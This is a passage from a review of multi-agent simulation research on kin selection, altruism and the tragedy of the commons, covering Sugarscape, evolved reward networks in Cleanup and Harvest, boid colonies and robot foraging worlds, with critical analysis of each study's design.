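A second experiment removed the ability to recognise opponents, so each agent had to treat them all alike. The researchers placed 64 agents in eight communities of eight, gave all members of a community the same three genes, and connected each agent to nine others on average. They varied how often these connections crossed between communities. Having fewer crossing links resembles limited dispersal in nature, where animals that stay close to their birthplace meet more relatives. If an agent has links to its whole community,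 seven of its nine partners are clones and its average similarity to a partner is 0.87. If links form at random, only one in nine is a clone and the average is 0.49. Cooperation was more common when fewer links crossed between communities and when the benefit was large relative to the cost. Some agents also cooperated when given ordinary rewards, although defecting always earned them a higher reward, so some of the cooperation was probably due to imperfect learning.

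The paper presents both results as matching Hamilton's rule, but they are less independent of the rule than the robot results. A learner whose reward changes by hb − c when it cooperates should cooperate whenever hb − c is positive, so the first experiment mainly confirms that simple learners can find the behaviour their rewards favour. Also, h differs from r. Two of the 64 gene combinations chosen at random match at half their positions on average, so h for a typical stranger is 1/2, but r is about 0 because relatedness measures similarity beyond the population average. At c/b = 0.4, these learners would therefore help typical strangers, while selection on own payoffs would work against that help.

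The paper also proposes three rewards for a world with births and deaths, but tests none of them. Under the "longevity" reward, an agent gets 1 point for each time step at which at least one copy of its genotype is alive, plus h for every other genotype still alive. An agent with a living clone would lose nothing by dying, so the reward would favour preserving the genotype over preserving the agent itself. The replication reward adds h for each birth and subtracts it for each death. The combined reward counts every living agent, weighted by h, so an extra copy of a genotype always increases the reward.

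### Families that forage, fight and reproduce

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) had already tested a version of the combined reward in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, when an agent dies, it also receives a final reward for the copies of its genes expected to live on, with later steps counting for less.

In the simpler of their two worlds, five founders each start a family of exact copies, so any two agents are either genetically identical or unrelated. An agent needs one unit of food per time step and can have offspring if it is of fertile age and has stored enough food. It can also attack its neighbours, and a killer takes half of its victim's food. Agents can see how closely related their neighbours are, but they have to learn how to use this information.

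The reward stayed the same throughout training, but behaviour went through four stages:

1. The agents learned to survive and attacked everyone they met.
2. They became better at finding food and began to reproduce. Families grew, relatives met more often, and violence within families drove the average lifespan down.
3. They learned to recognise kin and stopped attacking them, and the average lifespan reached its highest level.
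4. Old, infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them without fighting back. The population grew further, but the average lifespan fell.

The last two stages distinguish self-preservation from population success. A reward that counts living relatives favours staying alive while an agent's survival adds more to the family than its food would. Once the agent can no longer reproduce, its stored food may help the family more if a younger relative has it. An experimenter who measured only lifespan would have seen the fourth stage as a setback, even though the families were larger than ever.

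Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, scoring each family by its number of living members. These families were smaller and their members died younger. When two families from each method shared a world, the evolved families consistently died out. The comparison is more about training methods than kinship, because both methods rewarded family size in some form. CMA-ES was also at a disadvantage because it is designed for a fixed problem, and these families faced opponents that were also learning.

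The second world allowed partial kinship, because agents had 32 genes and each child inherited half from each parent. Agents again became better at preserving the founders' genes, and they seemed to meet mates by gathering in one part of the map. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* argues that these results don't yet demonstrate new social behaviour beyond teams. The clearest changes occurred in the simpler world, where every family is in effect a team.

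### Fishers who are partly altruistic

An agent can also show concern for others by planning as if they will act as it does. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, apply this idea to a shared fishery. They model it as a mean-field game, which has so many players that no single one affects the average, and each responds only to that average. The fish stock grows like the grass on the earlier pasture. Each fisher chooses how hard to fish, and the catch depends on that effort and on how many fish are left. The price falls as the total catch rises.

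A purely selfish fisher takes the average effort as given. A purely cooperative one plans as if everyone's effort will match their own. Fishers in between have a selfishness level λ and expect the average effort to be

λ × (the population's average effort) + (1 − λ) × (the fisher's own average effort)

At λ = 0.7, for example, a fisher who considers working 10% harder expects the average effort to rise by 3%, and so takes some of the damage to the stock into account. Fishing harder would also lower the expected price. The altruistic fishers therefore hold back partly to protect the fish and partly to keep the price up, as a cartel would.

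Dayanıklı and Laurière start the fish stock at 70% of its maximum and use 30% as the level below which managers should be concerned. With purely selfish fishers, the stock fell below that level. With full cooperation, it stayed at around 50%, close to the level at which fish multiply fastest. Making every fisher 30% altruistic was enough to keep the stock above the 30% level.

The same amount of altruism worked less well when it was divided unevenly among the fishers. In another version of the model, some fishers were fully cooperative and the rest fully selfish. The stock stayed above the line when 30% of the fishers were selfish but fell below it when half were. The selfish fishers worked harder and benefited from the cooperative ones, who cut back further to protect the stock. This problem didn't arise when every fisher was half altruistic.

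The model calculates an equilibrium, in which no fisher would want to change plans. Its fishers don't learn, reproduce or die. If a program copied fishers according to their profits, the mixed population would probably not last. A selfish fisher chooses the most profitable plan for the given stock and price, so it earns at least as much as a cooperative fisher with the same costs. Individual selection would then tend to increase the selfish share until the stock fell below the line. The uniformly half-altruistic population would face the same problem as soon as a mutation produced a more selfish fisher.

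Dayanıklı and Laurière's model also covers only a short period, and the fishers gain nothing from fish left in the sea at the end. The results therefore describe depletion over that period and can't establish whether the stock would survive indefinitely.

### Selfish and selfless societies in Sugarscape

Sugarscape is a simulated world that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Its agents live on a grid whose cells hold sugar and spice. They burn some of both at every step, starve if they run out, and move to gather more. In the version Nathaniel Kremer-Herman and several co-authors built, agents can also trade, lend, have children, catch diseases and kill one another for food.

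Kremer-Herman and Gupta, in *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers* (2024), gave every agent a selfishness factor s between 0 and 1. Before moving, an agent estimates how each possible move would affect its own happiness and its neighbours'. It multiplies the effect on itself by s and the effect on each neighbour by 1 − s, then adds the results. At s = 0.5, everyone counts equally. The rule follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's proposal to judge an act by the total happiness it produces.

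The researchers tested 101 values of s, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, using the same 100 random starting worlds for each value, for a total of 10,100 runs. Each run began with 250 agents and lasted 5,000 steps, at least 50 times an agent's maximum lifespan. All the agents in a run had the same s.

| Selfishness factor | Weight of own happiness relative to one neighbour's | Societies that died out |
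|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.01–0.05 | 0.01–0.05 | 1% |
| 0.06–0.49 | 0.06–0.96 | 1–2% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.51–0.80 | 1.04–4 | 1–2% |
| 0.81–0.85 | 4.3–5.7 | 5% |
| 0.86–0.90 | 6.1–9 | 21% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 10–19 | 56% |
| 0.96–0.99 | 24–99 | 67% |
| 1 | neighbours don't count | 62% |

Fully selfless societies failed because their agents ignored their own starvation when deciding whether to take food. They gave up food they needed whenever taking it would have made a neighbour even slightly worse off. When every agent does this, few survive to benefit from the others' generosity. Kremer-Herman and Gupta report that agents sacrificed themselves even when nobody took advantage of it.

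A tiny amount of selfishness (s = 0.01) prevented nearly all of these collapses. At that weight, an agent still gives up its own happiness if its neighbours gain more than 1/99 of what it loses, so most of the fatal sacrifices had probably given the neighbours almost nothing. Others-only fitness fails to discourage similar pointless sacrifices for the same reason, which is that it leaves out the actor's loss.

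Fully selfish societies failed through violence. Many agents started in barren places, and the stronger ones killed the weaker ones for their supplies in what the researchers call a "murderous period". Only societies with favourable starting conditions recovered. Average wealth was misleading because the deaths of the poorest agents raised it. It was higher in both extreme kinds of society than in the balanced ones.

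The absence of extinctions at exactly 0.50 may be luck. If the true extinction rate there were 1%, as it was at many nearby values, 100 runs would still contain no extinctions more than a third of the time. The results are better evidence for a wide safe range, from about 0.01 to 0.80, than for a special point in the middle.

These extinctions also differ from the collapse of the pasture. Sugar and spice always grow back towards each cell's original level, so greedy agents can't permanently ruin the land. The experiment tests whether a population can survive how its members treat one another, which is only part of the problem when they can also destroy the resource they depend on.

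### Greed that agents can adjust

A fixed selfishness factor can't respond to danger. In Kremer-Herman and Jiang, in *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents* (2025)'s rule, each agent keeps track of how many steps it could survive on its current supplies. If that number has fallen since the last step, the agent's selfishness rises by 0.01. If it has stayed the same or risen, selfishness falls by 0.01. The researchers compared adjustable and fixed agents in 200 starting worlds:

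| Selfishness at the start | Extinct societies, fixed | Extinct societies, adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 of 200 | 61 of 200 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 200 | 13 of 200 |
| 1 | 89 of 200 | 26 of 200 |

Adjustment helped societies that started at either extreme and slightly harmed those that started in balance. The selfish societies improved most. The agents that survived the early violence were gaining supplies, so the rule quickly made them less selfish, and they killed less. Their populations grew to about twice the size of those with fixed selfishness, and their supplies would have lasted 1.7 times as long.

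Fewer than half of the fixed extreme societies died out in this study, compared with more than 60% in the earlier one. The two studies used different releases of the software and different numbers of starting worlds. The extremes did badly in both, but the rate of collapse clearly depends on more than whether agents are selfish or selfless.

Kremer-Herman and Jiang suggest that the adjustable altruists didn't become selfish enough during the murderous period. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, in which a selfishness factor of 0.01 to 0.05 prevented almost all extinctions. Another possible explanation is that the rule lets an agent's selfishness factor return to exactly zero. An altruist whose supplies fall in one step and recover in the next is back at zero, so at any moment many agents may have been giving no weight to their own survival. Setting a minimum selfishness factor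 of 0.01 would test this explanation.

Average selfishness settled at about 52% among agents that started fully selfish and 25% among those that started selfless. The researchers take the first figure as a sign that agents move towards an ideal balance. However, their averages count every extinct society as zero. If all the extinctions had happened before the averages settled, the average among surviving societies would be about 60% for agents that started selfish and 36% for those that started selfless. The rule also doesn't measure how the society is doing. An agent's selfishness stops drifting when its supplies fall about as often as they don't, which may not happen at the level that is best for the population.

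### How much the rules of the world matter

Selfish societies in Sugarscape collapse more often when killing yields more food. In *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski (2025) varied the number of tribes and the maximum amount of food an attacker could take from its victim. Agents can attack only members of other tribes, so more tribes means more potential victims. The greedy agents in this study moved to wherever they could gain the most resources, while the cooperative ones counted everyone's happiness equally. In some runs, each greedy agent also received a basic income of one unit of sugar and one of spice per step.

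| Tribes | Maximum loot | Greedy, extinct of 200 | Greedy with basic income | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

With three tribes, one extra unit of loot more than doubled the number of greedy societies that died out. The basic income prevented most extinctions when loot was low, but prevented far fewer when loot was high. The agents were equally greedy in every row, so the consequences of their greed depended heavily on what they could gain from it. Cooperative societies survived under all four sets of rules.

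The societies described so far were uniform, which rules out the free riding seen in the mixed fishery. *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson, 2024) also tested societies that mixed fully selfish agents with agents that counted everyone's welfare equally. These societies began to do well once about 40% of their agents counted everyone equally. In the fishery, half was too few and 70% was enough. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because selfish fishers deplete a shared stock while selfish Sugarscape agents kill their neighbours.

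Neither the uniform societies nor these thresholds show whether generous agents would compete successfully with greedy ones over many generations. If selfishness were heritable and varied within a society, a greedy agent could leave more offspring than its neighbours, even if societies full of such agents tend to die out. Kremer-Herman and Jiang propose starting societies with agents at every level of selfishness, so that selection can act on the differences.

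## Simulations that select on individual and group success at once

A program can select among neighbours and among whole societies at once by splitting each agent's heritable material into parts and scoring each part differently. It might copy one part according to how well the agent does and another according to how well the whole group does. Fewer traits then have to evolve through the group score. This helps because individual skill evolves slowly under a group score, which doesn't show how much each agent contributed (the credit assignment problem).

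*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes a related family of machine-learning methods in which agents learn in an inner loop, and an outer loop occasionally replaces a weak agent with a copy of a strong one, including what the strong one has learned. The first of the two simulations below adds a group score to such a method.

### One reward network for five agents

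Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, introduced the split design in a paper first posted in 2018. Each of their agents has two neural networks. The policy network chooses the agent's moves and learns from reward during its life. The reward network supplies part of that reward, based on what all five players in a game have earned recently:

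total reward = own reward + v · σ(Wf + b)

Here f lists the five players' recent earnings, with the agent's own first. W, b and v are the numbers that evolve, and σ replaces negative values with zero. The reward network has only two hidden neurons, so it can encode only simple rules, such as a bonus when others eat. An apple's influence on f fades by 2.5% per step, halving about every 27 steps. Without this smoothing, the reward would depend on who happened to eat at that moment.

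For each game, the program draws five policy networks from a population of 50 and gives them all the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. It scores each policy network on its own agent's return, which is apples minus fines, and the reward network on the total return of all five agents. Both scores are moving averages in which the latest game counts for only a thousandth, so a network has to do well with many partners before the program copies it.

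The two timescales matter because a learner has trouble connecting the immediate reward for eating the last apple in a patch with the group's loss, which builds up over hundreds of steps. An evolved reward network can penalize the learner as it eats, because the outer loop has already compared the totals of whole games.

### Cleanup and Harvest

The agents play one of two games for 1,000 steps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) had already used both games to test hand-designed rewards.

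Cleanup is the river-cleaning game that Mohamed and colleagues also used. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples in a separate field until none grow. The game starts just past that point, so nobody can eat until somebody has spent time cleaning, which earns no reward.

Harvest resembles the orchard in which Willis and colleagues trained their agents. The chance that an apple grows on an empty spot depends on how many apples are left within two squares:

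| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |

Picking from a dense patch therefore does the group little harm, but picking from a sparse one can end growth there for the rest of the game. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

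In Harvest, unlike in the robot arena, the food supply depends on how much the agents leave uneaten, and games last long enough for the food to run out. But no agent can starve, and the orchard resets at the start of each game.

### Random and assortative matching

Wang and colleagues compared the shared reward network with four other arrangements. Under random matching, any five agents could meet. Under assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. Without a reward network, randomly matched agents settled at a group total of 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is the total five agents get in Harvest by picking apples as fast as they can.

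| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0 | 400 |
| Random | each agent's own | no better | moderately better |
| Assortative | none | no better | no better |
| Assortative | each agent's own | very high | very high |
| Random | one shared by the group | very high | very high |

When each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, evolution tended to make the networks selfish, as individual selection among strangers usually does. Assortative matching tended to make them cooperative instead, because agents whose networks led them to cooperate then met others that also cooperated. In terms of Hamilton's rule, the matching raised relatedness by bringing together agents that behaved alike.

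Assortative matching requires a reliable measure of cooperation, which the researchers had to supply. In Cleanup, they counted the steps an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, they treated an agent as cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, so an agent that was just bad at foraging would also count as cooperative. The shared reward network did as well as assortative matching without such a measure.

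It also matched the hand-written rewards of Hughes and colleagues, who subtracted points from an agent when its recent earnings differed from the others'. They tested a penalty for being ahead and a penalty for being behind, which they compared to guilt and envy. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent could keep the group from overharvesting by fining those that took too much, although the fines destroyed a large part of the group's return.

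The evolved reward networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended close to zero, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough to reward agents when others earned apples. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. They suggest that this game needed a more complex rule to stop others from overusing the apples. They examined the weights only after training and didn't test the explanation by changing them.

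A version of the reward network that used the players' expected future earnings did worse and gave less stable results than one that used past earnings. It could be of little use until the agents had learned to predict their earnings well.

### Sharing and scoring changed together

The shared reward network differed from the individual ones in two main ways. All five players carried the same network, and the program scored it on the group's total. The experiment didn't test either change alone, so it can't show directly how much each contributed.

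The theory from earlier suggests that most of the effect came from sharing the reward network. In clonal groups, individual and group scores favour the same behaviour, and the five players' copies of a shared network are clones. A helpful network would therefore do well whether the program scored it on one player's return or on the average of all five. Averaging makes the score less noisy but doesn't change which network is better.

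If each player carried a different network, scoring the networks by group success would still favour helpful acts, but much more weakly, as it does among strangers. Testing this untried condition would show how much of the improvement depends on players sharing a network.

The five policy networks in a game, by contrast, are unrelated, and selection among them still favours free riders. In Cleanup, an agent that stays in the apple field earns more than one that cleans the river, so the program is more likely to copy its policy network. The reward network has to undo this by retraining the copy, and the high totals show that it could. Agents that ignored their reward networks would have an advantage, but they cannot evolve to do so because every policy network learns from whatever reward the program gives it.

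A high total also doesn't mean that the agents share the work. Equality was generally lower in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the group did well. Mohamed and colleagues found the same pattern in their own version of Cleanup, where the most productive learners split into cleaners and eaters. In one of their variants, agents that used estimates of the others' rewards instead of the true values did share the work. Wang and colleagues gave every agent perfect knowledge of what the others earned, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

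### Colonies with births and deaths

Agents in the apple games never die, so those results concern resource use and cooperation but not survival. Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar split to colonies of boids, simulated creatures that move in two dimensions and are born and die throughout each run.

Selection within a colony uses a minimal criterion instead of scoring each boid. A boid dies if its resource level stays below 2 units for 40 steps, and it can reproduce if the level stays above 20 for 40 steps. Boids also die of old age when they are between 400 and 600 steps old. A training run lasts 4,000 steps, or more than six full lifespans, and a colony can have up to 50 members.

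All members of a colony share the same controller substrate, which forms the common basis of their neural networks. They also share a mutation operator, a small network that determines how offspring differ from their parents. Selection between colonies acts only on these shared parts. In each of 2,000 generations, the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES tries 50 sets of shared parameters, runs each in two different starting situations, and shifts its search towards those with the highest scores. A colony's score is

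F = Fₑ + μFₐ

Fₑ = Σᵢ Σₜ (resource grazed by boid i in step t − its metabolic cost)

Fₐ = Σᵢ Σₜ (age of boid i in step t, if it is alive)

The sums cover every step of the run and every boid that lived in the colony, including those that died before the end. Fₑ is the colony's net resource intake. Fₐ is its age-mass, which rewards colonies for keeping their members alive long. Each boid's contribution to Fₐ grows roughly with the square of its lifespan, so a boid that lives 600 steps adds about 180,000, while two that live 300 steps add about 90,000 between them.

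Age-mass has very little influence on the total, however, because its weight μ is 0.00000005. Even if all 50 boids lived through all 4,000 steps, the weighted age-mass would be only about 20, which is as much resource as one boid could graze in five steps at the maximum rate. Unless the program rescales the two terms before adding them, colonies compete almost entirely on net intake. Long life still helps them indirectly, because a living boid can keep grazing.

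### Grazing and exchange

Boids gain resource in two ways. Grazing brings new resource into the colony and rewards a boid for moving less than average. Exchange transfers resource between nearby boids, so it always adds up to zero across the colony, and the score doesn't include it. The same movements affect grazing, exchange and metabolic cost.

Over the generations, net intake and age-mass both rose and then levelled off. The average amount boids received through exchange rose too, although the colony score didn't reward it. The researchers suggest that exchange helped sustain the colony indirectly.

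A simpler possible explanation is that the average rose because colonies grew, without any boid exchanging more than before. The average divides the total received by the maximum number of boids, including empty places. If each boid receives 1 unit, the average is 0.2 when 10 of the 50 places are full and 0.8 when 40 are full. Dividing by the number of living boids would distinguish the two explanations.

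Chaturvedi and colleagues then ran the evolved colonies for 30,000 steps with room for 250 boids. They classified each boid as a grazer or an exchanger by where it had recently got most of its resource, or as "suboptimal" if its metabolism used more than either source supplied. Individual boids switched roles during their lives, but the proportions in the colony became fairly stable. Because they classified exchangers by what they received, without subtracting what they lost, two boids that passed the same resource back and forth could both qualify without either being better off.

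The researchers also removed the evolved parts in turn, in runs of 10,000 steps with up to 100 boids:

| Controller substrate | Mutations | Net intake | Resource received through exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| evolved | evolved operator | highest | sustained |
| evolved | random noise | slightly lower until it levels off | sustained |
| random | random noise | close to zero | close to zero |

Most of the improvement therefore came from the shared controller, and less came from the evolved mutations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring whole colonies, because the colonies with random controllers had no evolved foraging skill. A better control would evolve the shared controller by scoring boids individually and measure whether the colony gathered less.

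### Whether the colonies avoided a tragedy of the commons

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that selection at two levels can help groups avoid a tragedy of the commons, because members get resource from different sources. By a tragedy of the commons they mean the colony collapsing into a single way of gaining resource, not the ruin of a shared stock. Three features of the model make it a weak test of whether colonies can prevent such ruin.

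Each colony starts with five immortal boids, and all the others descend from them. These five would remain even if every mortal boid starved, and they may be able to rebuild the colony after a collapse. Immortal founders are useful during training because they keep a poor colony running long enough to get a score. But they also rule out extinction, the outcome that matters most for population survival.

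The grazing rule also limits how much the colony can graze, because the boids can't all move less than average all the time, whatever selection favours. Some of the mixture of roles may therefore come from how the researchers defined grazing, and a colony under individual selection alone might show it too.

Finally, the model has no stock of food that shrinks when the boids graze and regrows when they stop. Unlike the greedy agents on the pasture, boids can't exhaust their food, so there is no selection pressure for restraint.

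A boid can reach the threshold for reproduction with resource taken from its neighbours, and selection within the colony doesn't penalise this. If every boid lived this way, no new resource would come in, metabolism would use up what was left, and the mortal boids would starve. The evolved colonies avoided this by continuing to graze, plausibly because the colony score counts grazing but not exchange.

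Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, describe a method that could help test this. It looks for mutations that appear more often than chance would predict but leave smaller and shorter-lived lines of descendants. In simulated data, it detected mutations that changed fitness by 30% but not by 10%. Applied to the boids' family trees, it might show whether taking from neighbours spreads within colonies at the colonies' expense.

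Another model from the same research group has no immortal members, so either species can go extinct. In *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026) simulate sheep that graze and wolves that eat them. They first evolve each species' controllers, selecting for how much energy an individual gains during a run. They then freeze the controllers and use CMA-ES to tune the rules of the world, such as metabolic costs and the thresholds for birth and death. The world's score rewards population cycles and penalises several kinds of failure, with the most weight given to either species' population falling too low.

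The wolves depend on prey they can exhaust, so this model is closer to a shared pasture. But the animals' behaviour is already fixed, so they don't evolve restraint in response to the population score. If both species persist, it is because the rules allow animals bred for individual gain to coexist.

### Who has to share the component

In both designs, every member of a group carries the same version of the component selected on the group's result. That result therefore measures what happens when everyone uses the component, and no member can gain by carrying a greedier version than the others. A group score can also work when members differ, as it did for mixed teams of robots, but each member's contribution is then hard to separate from the others'.

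The rest of the agent doesn't have to be shared. Wang and colleagues moved policy networks between reward networks from game to game. They note that this differs from the usual picture of group selection, in which individuals belong to lasting groups. But the design does need several groups to compare, each with a different shared component.

Researchers have begun to use the same arrangement with written rules. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), all the language-model agents in a simulated society receive the same prioritized list of rules, and the program searches for lists that keep the society stable. *Internal vs. External* (2026) runs several full simulations for each candidate list and scores it on the society's average stability. As with a reward network, the score is assigned to the rules rather than to any one agent.

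In all these systems, the programmer ensures that everyone in a group has the same component. Wang and colleagues compare their reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well, even if the individuals who follow it don't. But people can break a norm while their neighbours keep it, whereas the agents could not abandon the shared network. If each agent could replace it with its own, the setup would be the same as individual reward networks under random matching, which did no better in Cleanup than having no reward network.

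## Simulations with no fitness formula, where agents reproduce if they survive

The boids in the previous section reproduced without individual scores, but a colony score still shaped the controllers they shared. Some researchers drop the colony score too, so their agents eat, reproduce and die under fixed physical rules alone.

### A threshold in place of a score

Most of these simulations use a minimal criterion, as the boids' colonies did. Any agent that passes a survival threshold may reproduce, even if it barely passes. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) traces the idea to a 2010 search method that looked for robots with new kinds of behaviour but kept only those that met a basic standard, such as staying inside a maze.

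Soros and colleagues varied the threshold for reproducing in Chromaria, a simulated world where creatures must find ground that matches their own colours and plant themselves there. When the match had to be 95%, the breeding population explored an average of 51 of the 216 colour classes. It explored about 179 at 87.5% and all of them at 75%. A strict threshold narrowed the search, much as strong selection does under a fitness score. In ten further runs, every creature had offspring whatever it did, and in all ten the creatures eventually stopped trying to plant themselves.

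Chromaria gives successful creatures turns at reproducing, so none can gain by succeeding more often. In a world with shared food, agents don't take turns. An agent can reproduce each time it meets the threshold, so its number of offspring depends on how long it lives and how steadily it eats. The Price equation implies that any heritable trait that tends to go with more offspring will spread, even though no fitness formula rewards it.

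The programmer still influences which traits help agents survive and reproduce, by setting the cost of movement, the speed of regrowth and the maximum age. The rules also affect which agents compete with each other. If offspring appear beside their parents and food grows in patches, an agent mostly competes with its neighbours, many of which are its relatives.

### A pasture that never resets

Hamon and colleagues simulated a world of 80,000 cells for a million steps without restoring the food or restarting the population. They describe it as containing thousands of agents, although their settings allow at most 1,000 to be alive at once. Each agent has a small neural network with a memory, and the network's weights don't change during the agent's life.

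An agent burns 0.025 units of energy per step, gains 1 unit from each piece of food and can store no more than 3. Whenever its energy has stayed above the threshold for 140 steps, it produces one offspring with a slightly mutated copy of its network. It dies after 200 steps without energy or at the age of 650 steps, so it can have at most four offspring.

These rules limit the reward for greed. One piece of food every 40 steps is enough to keep an agent's store steady, and anything it eats when the store is full is wasted. But even frugal agents can eat the pasture bare, because each one that stays fed keeps reproducing.

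Food grows mainly in empty cells next to existing food. Each of these cells has up to a 0.2% chance per step of growing food, depending on how fertile that part of the map is. Food can also appear in any empty cell, with a 0.005% chance per step.

In the run that Hamon and colleagues analyse most closely, food was plentiful at first and the population grew. The population then levelled off, while the food supply kept shrinking until only patches remained in a few corners of the map. After that, the food supply stopped declining. On shorter timescales, the population rose when food was plentiful and fell when it was scarce.

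The average lifespan rose throughout the decline in food, so it gave no warning that the pasture was close to ruin.

Hamon and colleagues say that food appearing at random dampened the collapse. A rough calculation supports this. On a bare map, 80,000 cells, each with a 0.005% chance of producing food per step, would produce an average of four pieces per step, enough to feed 160 agents if they found them all. Overgrazing can't reduce this supply, whereas nothing grows on the pasture in the first section once the stock reaches zero.

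Even with random growth, the population collapsed after several generations in three of the five runs. In the other surviving run, the agents stripped the map of its patches and lived mostly on scattered new pieces of food.

### Tests for restraint

After about 200,000 steps of the main run, two strategies coexisted. Some agents travelled in nearly straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed beside a patch and waited for it to spread.

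Hamon and colleagues tested 50 evolved agents to find out whether the second kind held back deliberately or just moved slowly. They put each agent alone in small worlds with different amounts of food and measured its greediness as the share of 20-step periods with food in view in which it ate. Nine of the 50 were significantly less greedy when food was abundant than when it was scarce. With a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce only two or three such results, so some agents had probably evolved restraint, though most showed no sign of it.

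The researchers then let the agents reproduce in the world with the most food. Average consumption per agent rose as new agents appeared, but the groups later slowed down again and spread out beside the food without eating it. Competition therefore weakened the agents' restraint but didn't eliminate it.

It is still unclear why agents guard a patch and wait. Waiting may be in an agent's own interest, because it can eat from the patch later. Waiting may also help feed its offspring, which are born beside it. Hamon and colleagues raise the possibility that offspring benefit but leave it for future work.

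### Robots that leave food uneaten

In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, Montanier and Bredeche (2011) designed a world where they expected selfish eating to drive the population extinct. It contains 100 simulated robots and 800 food items, each worth up to 50 units of energy. A robot burns 1 unit per step and decides how much of each item to take. An item disappears for the full regrowth delay if the robot takes all of it, but returns in half the time if the robot takes half.

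Each robot carries one active genome and reproduces by transmitting mutated copies of it to nearby robots. After 400 steps, it deletes its own genome and picks one at random from those it has received, without comparing how well they performed. If a robot runs out of energy, it stops and loses its genome. A genome therefore spreads by keeping its robot running and bringing it near many others.

Montanier and Bredeche measured altruism as the energy a robot had room for but left in the food item. They tried 16 maximum delays from 25 to 400 steps, with 600 runs of 800 generations at each. With delays shorter than 100 steps, robots typically left almost nothing. At longer delays, robots left some food, but the amount stayed roughly constant as conditions got harsher and more robots stopped.

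The amount was small. *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion* (Montanier and Bredeche, 2013) reports that it settled at about 5 of the 50 units in a similar world.

Evolution didn't settle on the behaviour that kept the most robots running. When Montanier and Bredeche moved populations from a delay of 400 steps to one of 200, the robots briefly became more selfish and more of them stayed active. Both figures then drifted back to their usual levels for a 200-step delay. Montanier and Bredeche suggest that their algorithm trades survival against the stability of its own dynamics, but say they can't fully explain why the best survivors disappear.

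The regrowth rule may be part of the answer. With a delay of 400 steps, an item supplies at most 1 unit every 8 steps, whether robots take all of it or half. If robots need another 100 steps to find it each time, taking everything yields 50 units per 500 steps, while taking half yields 25 per 300, or about 42 per 500. Leaving some food makes the item available again sooner, but it doesn't speed up growth the way it did on the earlier pasture. Restraint can therefore help other robots while reducing the total harvest.

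Kinship also had a mixed effect. In another version, each robot compared three of the genomes it had received and chose the one most similar to its previous genome. This roughly doubled the level of altruism, but fewer robots stayed active, and the number of runs that ended in extinction didn't change significantly.

The 2013 experiments give clearer evidence that restraint can help a population survive. The researchers made every robot in a population leave either 5 or 40 units of each item, then lengthened the delay every 4,000 steps until every population died out. At first, populations that left 5 units survived more often. Those that left 40 did better once the delay reached about 4,000 steps, ten times as long as a robot keeps one genome. By then the world could supply only about 10 units per step, enough for ten of the 100 robots. Populations in which the amount could evolve rarely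 did worse than both fixed groups at either stage.

In the populations where the amount was fixed, robots could not mutate to become greedier, so the survival of those populations shows only how restraint benefits a population. The experiments in which the amount evolved show how much restraint selection maintains.

### Parents that feed their young

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) tested the role of kinship more directly in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. Up to 2,500 agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where plants appear at random. An agent needs at least 85 units of energy to reproduce, and producing each offspring uses 30. It can also give 20 units, the value of one plant, to an agent directly in front of it.

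Feeding another agent doesn't help the giver survive. But agents reproduce without a mate, so a child inherits its parent's whole network apart from small mutations. Their relatedness is therefore close to 1, and Hamilton's rule predicts that parents will feed their young whenever the energy would help the child more than it would help the parent.

The researchers raised the value of help by making life harder for agents less than 100 steps old. In some runs these infants got less energy from each plant, and in others they often failed when they tried to eat or move. The researchers did 20 runs of 500,000 steps at each setting. To estimate the benefit of being fed, they compared the lifespans of infants that had received food with those of infants that hadn't.

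Parents fed others more in runs where this benefit was larger, and directed more of the food to their own offspring than chance encounters would explain. The effects were moderate. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation between runs in the amount of feeding and 12% of the variation in how selective it was. The estimate is imperfect because infants that got food may have had other advantages, such as a healthy parent nearby.

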